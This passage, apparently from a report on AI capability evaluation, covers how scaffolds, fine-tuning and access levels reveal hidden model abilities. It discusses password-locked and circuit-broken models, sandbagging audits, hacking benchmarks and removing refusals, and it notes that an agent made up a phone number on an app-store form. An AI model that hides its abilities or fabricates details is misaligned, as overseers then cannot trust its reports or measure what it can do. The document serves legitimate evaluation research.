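McFadyen and colleagues ran every model in the same simple scaffold, so their results don't show what a skilled engineer or better software could add. Those gains can be larger than the ones from extra tokens, and sometimes no number of tokens will make up for a bad scaffold.

### How a scaffold changes a score

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024 with about the simplest scaffold possible. It showed the model the task and a record of its work so far, picked out the next action from the model's reply, carried it out, added the result to the record and started again. The model had a command line, Python and a way to submit its answer. The scaffold cut off very long results. If the record grew too long for the model to read, the scaffold removed the middle and kept the instructions, the first few actions and the most recent ones.

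Small faults in scaffolding can make a capable model fail. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2024) tested agents on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking challenges. The benchmark's original scaffold allowed ten actions per challenge and let the model see only the last five, with 500 characters of each result. Agents often found the flag but ran out of actions before they could submit it. The researchers let the agent see its full history, gave it more turns and installed the software it kept trying to use.

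A scaffold can also catch a model's mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes filled its output with blank space, and in one METR run this broke a command and ended the attempt. In another run, the model had to find the word that produces a particular code when put through a standard function. It tried one search, then submitted "fence", apparently at random. A scaffold that made the model check its answer would have shown that "fence" produces a different code.

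Some scaffolds have the model write a plan before it acts, or propose several actions and pick the best. But a more complex scaffold doesn't always help. Turtayev and colleagues built an agent that explored several lines of attack in parallel, and it did no better than their simpler design.

### METR's review of GPT-4o's failures

METR wanted to know how much ability its simple scaffold was hiding. Trained reviewers identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed GPT-4o runs, and METR sorted the mistakes into the categories of its 2024 protocol. It judged 78 of them (51%) spurious, 68 (45%) real and 6 (4%) trade-offs. It also labelled each mistake by type, and five types made up about three-quarters of the total:

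| Type of mistake | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drew a wrong conclusion while deciding what to do next | 43 | 28% |
| Made a badly flawed plan | 25 | 16% |
| Submitted an answer too early | 18 | 12% |
| Wrote faulty code | 15 | 10% |
| Misread the result of an earlier action | 12 | 8% |

METR tested whether ten failed runs would succeed without a mistake that looked easy to fix, since a run may have other problems too. In each run, the model had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that nothing in its earlier reasoning supported. Staff rewound the run to that point, drew new actions from the model until one didn't contain the mistake, and let the run continue. They repeated this whenever the mistake came back. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six got stuck repeating almost the same action until they ran out of tokens.

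A person did the repairs, but a scaffold might be able to do them automatically. METR showed GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, 20 examples of this mistake, and the model recognised all of them. A useful checker would also have to avoid flagging correct steps.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the elicitation gap. If a model succeeds in 30% of its runs, half of its failures are spurious, and repairs rescue 40% of those, its success rate would rise by 14 points to 44%. But the 40% comes from only ten repaired runs. Its 95% confidence interval is 12% to 74%, so the model's repaired success rate could be anywhere from 34% to 56%. METR also chose runs from tasks where it expected spurious failures, and repaired only one type. Its review is better evidence that the gap was substantial than of how large it was.

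METR knew of no change an engineer could make in a few hours that would have substantially improved GPT-4o's results. But even when a team is right that it has no quick fixes left, its results may still fall far short of what the model can do.

### Hacking tests repeated with better scaffolds

When Meta published its CyberSecEval 2 benchmark in 2024, its researchers concluded that language models in their present state weren't likely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically difficult because it gave the model an entire program and asked for a single answer, with no room to reason or try anything out.

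Glazunov and Brand put the same models into a scaffold called Naptime, which allowed up to 16 steps and provided tools that a human security researcher would use. They also ran the original set-up repeatedly, which separates the effect of the scaffold from that of extra attempts. The table shows the scores for GPT-4 Turbo, where 1.00 is perfect.

| Test | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
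|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Advanced memory corruption, corrected | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow test, most of the improvement came from the Naptime scaffold. Twenty attempts with the original prompt scored far lower than one attempt with Naptime.

The improvement on the memory corruption test was big, but only about half the size of the one in Google's headline, which compares 0.76 with the previous best score of 0.24. Glazunov and Brand had also changed how the test detected success, and this alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt from 0.16 to 0.32. They then found that some of the problems had an unintended easy solution. After they removed it, the fair comparison at 20 attempts was between 0.32 and 0.55.

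The original prompt for the buffer overflow test left out that the model had to find and exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining this, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over 20 attempts.

Palisade's best agent solved 95% of the InterCode-CTF challenges, compared with 29%, 40% and 72% in earlier work by other teams. Those teams used different models, and Palisade left out 15 of the 100 challenges, mostly because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. Counting those 15 as failures would lower its score to 81%.

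A cleaner comparison uses the same model, GPT-4o, on the same 85 challenges. GPT-4o solved 43 with the original scaffold and ten attempts, and 78 with Palisade's improved scaffold and only five attempts. Adding a planning step by a stronger model, o1-preview, raised the total to 81.

Turtayev and colleagues then removed one improvement at a time from the best version. The agent solved eight fewer challenges when they restored the old way of reading the model's commands, four fewer when they cut the number of turns from 30 to ten, and three fewer when they took away the extra software. An evaluator who neglected only one of these would have missed little of what the agent could do, but one who neglected all of them would have missed almost half.

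Some of the flags may have been in the models' training data. An agent that Palisade told to submit flags without solving anything got nine right, though seven of these were probably easy to guess. Memorisation can't easily explain why GPT-4o did so much better in one scaffold than in another, since its training data was the same in both.

Similar claims about newer models rest on weaker evidence. In *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) report that GPT-5 doubled the performance of their company's automated hacking agent, although OpenAI had found GPT-5's cyber abilities comparable to those of earlier models. Kellogg (2025) describes XBOW's chart of success rates on its internal benchmark, which shows Anthropic's Opus 4.1 at just under 60% and GPT-5 at about 85%. The doubling must therefore refer to a different measure or an older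 model.

XBOW sells this agent and chose the benchmark, which wasn't the one OpenAI used. Its claim is also about changing the model inside a fixed scaffold, so it doesn't measure how much the scaffold added. If the claim is right, though, cheap tests can also hide differences between models. Two models can look equally good in a basic scaffold because it limits them both, and the difference appears only in a better one.

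Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a jump in success rates on the company's own difficult challenges, where they had stayed near zero. Irregular credits the combination of frontier models and improved scaffolds, so here too the newer models account for part of the gain. It also found that the models still struggled in noisy, open-ended settings.

### The same model with and without its memory

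A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, uses a plain scaffold so that it can compare models from different companies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that this scaffold lowered its models' scores. OpenAI's models reason privately before they act. The scaffold discarded that reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from only a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record became too long, the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves.

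OpenAI changed two settings to match how its models run in its own products. Sol kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record grew too long, it received a summary of the older part. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later got similar results.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave scores for both kinds of scaffold, this time on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The "Standard harness" lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter harness" keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long records.

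| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

ARC Prize's summary gives Astra's best score as 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter. The gap was 36 points when both runs used maximum reasoning effort and 45 points when both used high. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with the most.

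An evaluator who responded to the 62.7% by doubling the budget would have spent a lot of money on a poor substitute for the better scaffold. The standard runs already cost more at every level. On the games that Astra solved both with and without the adapter, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

The two scaffolds also made it easy to misjudge progress. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the new model accounted for about 55 points of the apparent 92-point jump.

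Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even bigger effect for Anthropic's Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. Strands makes the scaffold it tested, and its result would need independent confirmation on the unpublished games before it could be strong evidence.

### Hidden ability or added help

A better scaffold may reveal what a model can do, or it may do part of the work for it. In Astra's case, it seems to have revealed hidden ability. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the model was identical in both runs, which differed only in how much of its own thinking it could keep. The adapter contained no hints about the games. It restored something that the standard harness had taken away and that OpenAI's customers normally have.

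ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. Astra built tools for each game, including programs that searched for a route through a maze. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no such help. That distinction makes sense when comparing the model with people, but it matters less when testing for dangerous capabilities, because attackers will let the model write and run code too.

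If a security specialist writes a scaffold that does nine-tenths of an attack and leaves the model to fill in the rest, the success reflects the specialist's skill more than the model's. One way to check whether a scaffold is supplying the skill is to test a weaker model in it. On a buffer overflow test with one attempt allowed, the Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.71, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's only from 0.01 to 0.04. If Naptime had supplied the skill, both models should have improved a lot. The stronger model had an ability that the weaker one mostly lacked, and it needed Naptime's tools to use it.

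The attacker also has to be able to get the same help. Anyone can switch on two settings, but a novice can't use a scaffold that takes ten specialists three months to build until somebody publishes it.

### Getting an agent to keep trying

Sometimes an agent has all the tools it needs but stops too soon. In June 2026, researchers studied this with tasks in which an agent had to improve something by trial and error. The agent, usually Anthropic's Opus 4.6, wrote instructions for another model that produced poems. A judge model scored the poems on criteria hidden from the agent, and the agent had to infer those criteria from a limited number of scores.

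The more scores the agent was allowed to use, the smaller the share it used. The researchers roughly doubled its final result by making two changes together. They told the agent that the task was learnable and gave it general advice on how to search. Each time it submitted an answer, they also replaced it with a fresh copy, which received a summary and all the earlier results. Encouragement alone could also help substantially. With up to 1,000 scores to use, GPT-5.5's result rose from 0.133 to 0.412 on the researchers' scale after they told it that near-perfect results were possible.

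Putting pressure on the agent worked less well. When the scaffold answered every submission by telling it to work harder, the agent wrote in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of ideas, and on average it had used less than half of its supply of scores. When told it had to use 95% of the supply before the final grading, it wasted scores on prompts it had already tested. A long appeal to try hard didn't help, and neither did a more elaborate setup with a manager agent and several assistants.

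This was one family of tasks with five hidden judges, and writing poetry is very different from tasks involving weapons. The agent also learned from the encouragement that a score of about 4 was poor and about 9 was achievable, which someone working on an unsolved problem wouldn't know. But an evaluator usually knows that a test task has a solution, and can tell the model so in one sentence.

### Studying a few tasks closely

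An evaluator with a fixed budget can run hundreds of short tasks automatically, or have experts watch an agent attempt one or two long ones. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for running more of these long, closely watched tasks alongside ordinary benchmarks. They point out that large samples are necessary for measuring average performance, but someone who wants to know the most an agent can do needs its best performance. With only a few tasks, people can step in when the agent hits an irrelevant obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, and then read the full record of what it did.

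As a trial, researchers asked an agent built on Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They spent about eight hours setting up the accounts and computer, and did two practice runs to find faults in the scaffold. In the main run, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app, all in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

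People had to intervene five times. Apple's rules or a software crash caused four of these interventions. The agent caused the fifth by forgetting where it had stored some login details, but it recovered after asking for help. An automatic benchmark could have recorded any of the five as a failure of the whole task.

The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was spent on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent changed its method without being told to and cut the cost of checking from $35 an hour to $3. The records also show that it made up a phone number for Apple's form, and a pass-or-fail score would not have shown either this or the change of method.

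Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this approach. Other researchers can't easily repeat such a test or use it to rank models, and the more people help, the harder it is to tell what the agent did on its own. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time will sometimes succeed on its first try.

This method is good at finding dangerous capabilities that a benchmark has missed, since one genuine success is enough to show that the agent has the capability. If the agent fails, the detailed record helps experts judge what stopped it. But the most dangerous tasks still have to be run in a simulated setting, which brings back some of the artificial obstacles.

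### Whether the gap is shrinking

The most striking increases in the hacking tests came from models released before late 2024. Developers have since changed how they train their models, which may have left outside engineers less room to improve the models' performance.

Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning. If the training tasks involve many steps and tools, the model learns to plan, notice errors and check its work, which engineers used to build into the scaffold. On this view, the developer has already done much of the elicitation by the time an evaluator receives the model. Even with GPT-4, METR's own work improved performance less than OpenAI's training had.

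The argument is strongest for tasks like those in training, such as programming, where a computer can check the answer. The model may have had much less training on messier tasks, where success is hard to check. An evaluator could allow for this by assuming that, with good elicitation, the model would do as well on the messy tasks as it does on the ones it was trained on. That gives a rough safety margin, though someone has to decide which training tasks are as hard as the messy ones. This approach could also miss an unusual ability that no training task rewards. Help with biological weapons is a worrying case, because developers have little reason to train for it and answers are slow to check.

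The best direct evidence for a small gap between scaffolds in programming is METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). METR normally uses two general-purpose scaffolds. ReAct is a plain loop of actions and results, while Triframe has the model propose several actions and rate them before each step. METR used Opus 4.5 to compare ReAct with Claude Code, Anthropic's product for programmers. It then compared Triframe with OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.

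METR repeatedly drew random samples from its data and recalculated the time horizons to see how much chance could have affected the results. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, essentially a tie. Codex did so in only 14.5%, so if anything METR's scaffold did better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. METR also tried giving Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, which barely changed the estimate.

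The commercial scaffolds were at a disadvantage partly because they were designed for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the end, identified the result as poor and submitted it anyway. METR thought that a few changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might produce moderately better results. It also tested GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained specifically for Codex, though it doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon.

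A commenter on the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* said that OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, generally do better in Codex than elsewhere. Someone replied that METR had found no significant difference. METR has also tried Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and seen no major improvement, but that test didn't cover the later models. Users' impressions may be accurate for supervised work without showing much about how well an agent works alone.

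METR's comparison and the ARC-AGI-3 results are compatible. METR compared scaffolds that were all reasonably good and found little difference in performance. ARC Prize's standard harness removed something that Astra had come to depend on in training, and the score fell by more than a third. Reinforcement learning may well have reduced how much a brilliant scaffold raises scores and increased how much an unsuitable one lowers them. If so, an evaluator today needs less ingenuity than in 2024 but more information from the developer about how the model normally runs. METR's preliminary results fit this on a small scale, since Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

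### A test that could settle the dispute

To find out whether the gap is shrinking, researchers would have to measure it the same way for several generations of models. They could take four models released between 2024 and 2026, if developers still offer the older ones, and run each in a plain scaffold, a good general one and the developer's own. A team of experts would then spend a month per model building the best scaffold it could, using only practice tasks. The final comparison would use new tasks and the same token budget for every scaffold.

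Testing each of four models in each of four scaffolds, with five attempts at each of 100 tasks, would take 8,000 attempts. UK AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt at its hacking challenges. At that rate, the computation would cost about $80,000. Four months of a skilled team's time would probably cost more.

At least half of the tasks should differ from those developers use for reinforcement learning and have results that only an expert can judge. Some should test skills close to the dangerous ones. If the experts' advantage over the plain scaffold shrank with each model generation on programming but not on these other tasks, the optimists would be right only about the benchmarks they cite, not about the tests that matter most for safety.

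The researchers would also need to choose their measure in advance. Suppose the experts raise an old model's success rate from 20% to 40% and a new model's from 80% to 90%. In percentage points, the new model gained half as much as the old one. But the experts eliminated half of the new model's failures, compared with a quarter of the old model's. Comparing the length of task each model can complete would avoid some of this ambiguity, provided the set included tasks too long for the newest model to complete, even with its best scaffold.

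## What fine-tuning access reveals

Unlike extra tokens, better scaffolds and expert prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It can bring out abilities that nobody has managed to elicit with a prompt.

A prompt only helps if it gets the model out of whatever habit is producing its bad answers, and the evaluator has to guess which words will do that. The cause of the habit can be easy to miss. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier research in which some language models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated. With fine-tuning, the evaluator doesn't have to find the cause. The training software measures how likely the model was to give the correct answer, then adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. If the model already has the skill, a small adjustment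 may be enough.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | Send prompts to the version that customers get | Abilities behind refusals and safety filters, or that need a prompt nobody tried |
| Version without refusals | Send prompts without refusals getting in the way | Abilities that need a prompt nobody tried |
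| Limited fine-tuning service | Train the model on chosen examples, using the methods the developer offers | Abilities that need another training method, or examples the developer won't allow |
| Full weights | Train the model in any way, and read or alter its internal activity | Abilities that nobody thinks to test or knows how to train for |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access differently, into three levels. "Black-box" access covers the first two rows, where the evaluator sees only what the model writes. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token. "White-box" access includes all the internals and the ability to fine-tune. Even the probabilities alone can save money. If the evaluator can see that the model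 gave the right option on a multiple-choice question a 30% chance, they don't need to ask the question dozens of times to estimate that figure.

More access also creates more risk for the developer. A malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals to help with a cyberattack, and the model's output probabilities can reveal details of its size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks. For example, outsiders could fine-tune the model and study its internals through a controlled interface, without receiving the weights. Some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too inefficient for companies to rely on at scale.

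### Hiding an ability on purpose

If fine-tuning raises a model's score to 60%, an evaluator still doesn't know whether the model could have reached 90%. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding an ability they could measure. They trained a capable model to answer well only when the prompt contained a secret password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could then measure the model's full ability with the password and check how much of it an elicitation method recovered without the password.

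In the coding test, for example, a model with 7 billion weights imitated the poor answers of one with 1 billion. The other main tests were mathematics problems, explanations of bugs in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

On tasks that required long answers, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, and 512 demonstrations weren't much better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, possibly because a model can learn so little from a one-letter answer. Training in one area also tended to improve performance in others. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored the model's performance in the rest, even when each branch had a different password.

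The demonstrations had to be good, though. When they came from a weaker model, the student did better than its teacher but often fell well short of its own hidden ability, however many examples it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. This is much cheaper than hiring experts, but it may leave a large elicitation gap.

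Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones, but no demonstrations. It was less reliable than training on demonstrations because the locked model had to produce some good answers before training could reward them. When a model was locked by making it imitate a weaker one, reinforcement learning recovered most of its coding ability, since the weaker model sometimes got the answer right. It did worse on mathematics, where the weaker model was very bad. It failed when the researchers locked a model so that it produced random text.

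### Harder locks

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues built a tougher test in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They used ordinary password-locked models and also made "circuit-broken" ones, which disrupt their internal processing when the password is missing. Prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability on code generation. An evaluator who had tested prompts only on multiple-choice questions would have overestimated how well they worked on code.

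In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) later tried several methods on base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and instruct models, which had. The table shows the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions without the password.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
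|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |

Prompting clearly beat fine-tuning on the ordinary locked models, probably because multiple-choice questions need many more demonstrations than the few the researchers trained on. On the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning did far better than prompting with five worked examples, but writing the start of the answer for the model did slightly better than fine-tuning. An evaluator who gets fine-tuning access should therefore keep trying prompts as well.

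A single fine-tuning run can also mislead. In a separate experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues told ordinary models to do badly, then tried to undo this by training. When they fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-32B, its MMLU accuracy averaged 64% over five runs, with a spread of about 19 points either way. An evaluator with time for only one run could easily have gotten a low score.

Niyigaba and colleagues reduced the spread to about 1 point and raised the average to 70% by training only certain parts of the model. They compared its internal activity when it was performing normally and when it was underperforming, then picked the parts whose connections with related parts had weakened most. This is some evidence that access to a model's internals is useful, although the method needs testing on models that underperform without being told to.

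### The auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), UK AISI tested whether a team of evaluators could spot underperforming models. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. Both had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. The red team also gave some models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

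The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
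| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Before it could fine-tune the models, it concluded that only Cedar was fit for release. Prompts had raised the scores of some honest models more than Cedar's. The team was also suspicious of Yew, a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing, because it expected a model of Yew's total size to do better.

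The blue team exposed Cedar by fine-tuning it on one worked solution from a stronger model, which raised its score above the level it reached with the password. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking challenges. When the researchers tried it afterwards, one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

But fine-tuning also raised the scores of honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions. A small model that the blue team knew to be honest gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. On noughts and crosses, most models went from varying scores to nearly perfect scores, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the moves in the demonstration.

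Taylor and colleagues concluded that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. For a developer checking a model against a capability threshold, removal may be enough. If one training example raises the score by 20 points, the original score understated what the model could do with a little training, whether or not the model had been sandbagging.

For Oak, the demonstration had to come from the right task. Training it on other subjects did not raise its hacking score, whereas training Cedar on a science question raised Cedar's by 17 points, because Cedar underperformed on almost everything. Training both models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help. An evaluator who can't get a good demonstration of the dangerous task itself could miss a model like Oak.

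The result is strong for these two models, but both were built from Llama 3.3 70B, and the tests all had clear right answers. Both models had also been trained to underperform as a fixed habit. A model that chose to hide an ability for its own reasons might resist the fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI estimated what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the published weights of gpt-oss-120b, in a test whose methods METR reviewed. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the resources to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing dangerous requests, then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

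The biology results improved substantially, mostly because of removing refusals and letting the model browse the web. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The model hadn't been refusing those tasks before fine-tuning, and it usually failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too soon. None of the other elicitation methods OpenAI tried added more than 4 percentage points. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

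Overall, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold. It did only slightly better than other open-weight models, but OpenAI had not fine-tuned those, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk. That is the safer error when deciding whether to release a model. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

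Testing the fine-tuned model gives much better evidence of what an attacker could do than testing the released version would have, but it doesn't establish a worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple scaffolds. They also didn't restore the hazardous biological data that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. An attacker could try larger training sets, better scaffolds and restoring the filtered data. A better scaffold might fix some of the failures that limited the model's performance in cybersecurity.

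### Revealing a skill or teaching one

Training on one demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the training did more than restore what the red team had hidden. It is unclear from the score alone whether the training taught Oak new skills or drew out ability that even the original model had never shown.

Natural hidden abilities may be harder to recover than planted ones, because researchers train a password-locked model to do the task well before they lock it. Greenblatt and colleagues tried to make their test more realistic by locking some very small models from the start of training. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, which is still a small number, but they were doing a toy task with simple functions. Some natural abilities may instead be easier to recover, because most aren't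 hidden by anything as deliberate as circuit breaking.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) offers some evidence about natural knowledge. Researchers fine-tuned a model to match medical terms with their catalogue codes. The model already had some hidden knowledge of certain pairs. It learned those more accurately and finished learning them after ten passes through the training data, but was still learning unfamiliar pairs at the twentieth. The same training run revealed existing knowledge and taught new pairs, and the final score would have combined the two.

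*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Such a small change seems unlikely to store a complex new skill, so the model probably had much of it already.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from training. They start from how surprised the model is by each correct answer. If it gave that answer a 25% chance, the surprise is 2 bits, and if it gave it an 87% chance, about 0.2 bits. The measure, called excess description length, is

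EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the model's surprise at each of the *n* training examples, measured just before it learns from that example. *L* is the trained model's average surprise on new questions.

Suppose two models each train on 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. Both start by guessing, with a surprise of 2 bits per question, and end at 0.2 bits. The first model improves all at once after a single example, so its total surprise is 2 + 99 × 0.2 = 21.8 bits. Subtracting the 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits it would have totaled at its final level leaves 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily, averaging 1.1 bits per question for a total of 110, which leaves 90 after the same subtraction. The second model had to absorb 50 times as much information to reach the same score, so the first probably had the skill already.

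*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and finds that when training reveals an existing ability, a few bits, often from one example, can bring a model to a large share of its best performance. But needing few bits doesn't prove that the ability was already there. In noughts and crosses, one demonstration was enough because there was so little to learn. A model may also improve quickly at first because it is learning the answer format.

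Evaluators can roughly check whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it by giving the same training to a comparison model that they believe lacks the ability. If the tested model's score rises from 30% to 55% and the comparison model's from 30% to 40%, training appears able to teach about 10 points, so the other 15 are more likely to be hidden ability. This is only suggestive, because the tested model might learn faster.

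The distinction between revealing and teaching a skill matters most when attackers can't fine-tune the model. They, or the model acting on its own, could still use a hidden skill, but not one that training added to the evaluator's copy. If attackers have the weights, it matters more how hard it would be for them to bring the ability out. Almost anyone could bring out an ability that appears after one example, but a lone criminal may not be able to get the thousands of expert demonstrations that another ability requires.

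### How much access is enough

The evidence so far suggests that whether evaluators need fine-tuning depends on why the ability is hidden. In OpenAI's biology tests, a version of the model that didn't refuse and could browse the web well would probably have shown most of the gain, so an evaluator worried about refusals may not need fine-tuning. But 160 person-hours of work without fine-tuning failed to expose Cedar, while training on one example exposed it. If sandbagging is a realistic possibility, evaluators need at least a limited fine-tuning service and enough time to use it on every important task.

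A larger auditing game could test this. Researchers could give four teams the same models and the same number of hours, but different levels of access. Some models would have planted abilities, locked in several ways, and some would have no hidden abilities. Others would be older models in which users found an ability that the original tests had missed, provided the teams didn't know about the discovery.

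The researchers would measure how much known ability each team recovered, and how much the same methods raised the scores of models that lacked that ability. If the team given a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests recovered 90% and the team with full weights recovered 95%, handing over the weights would rarely be worth the security risk. If the first team recovered only 40%, a low score from prompting alone would be weak evidence that a model was safe. Access to a fine-tuning service might work nearly as well as full weights on tasks with good demonstrations and much less well on others, so the game should include tasks that nobody can demonstrate well.

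## How much time, access and effort evaluators have had in practice

The developer usually decides how long outside evaluators have and how much access they get. Before a release, some have had no access, some less than a week and some more than 20 working days. A developer's own testers also have to fit their work around a launch date.

### OpenAI's testing time in 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had six months of testing, but testers had only days for o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, and quotes one who said "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

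The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. The short deadlines affected OpenAI's staff and outside groups. The sources said the tests had become less thorough, and they thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

Eight sources are a lot for a story like this, so the basic claim is probably right. Other outlets soon repeated it, but their articles, including *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025), relied on the same Financial Times report, so they aren't independent confirmation.

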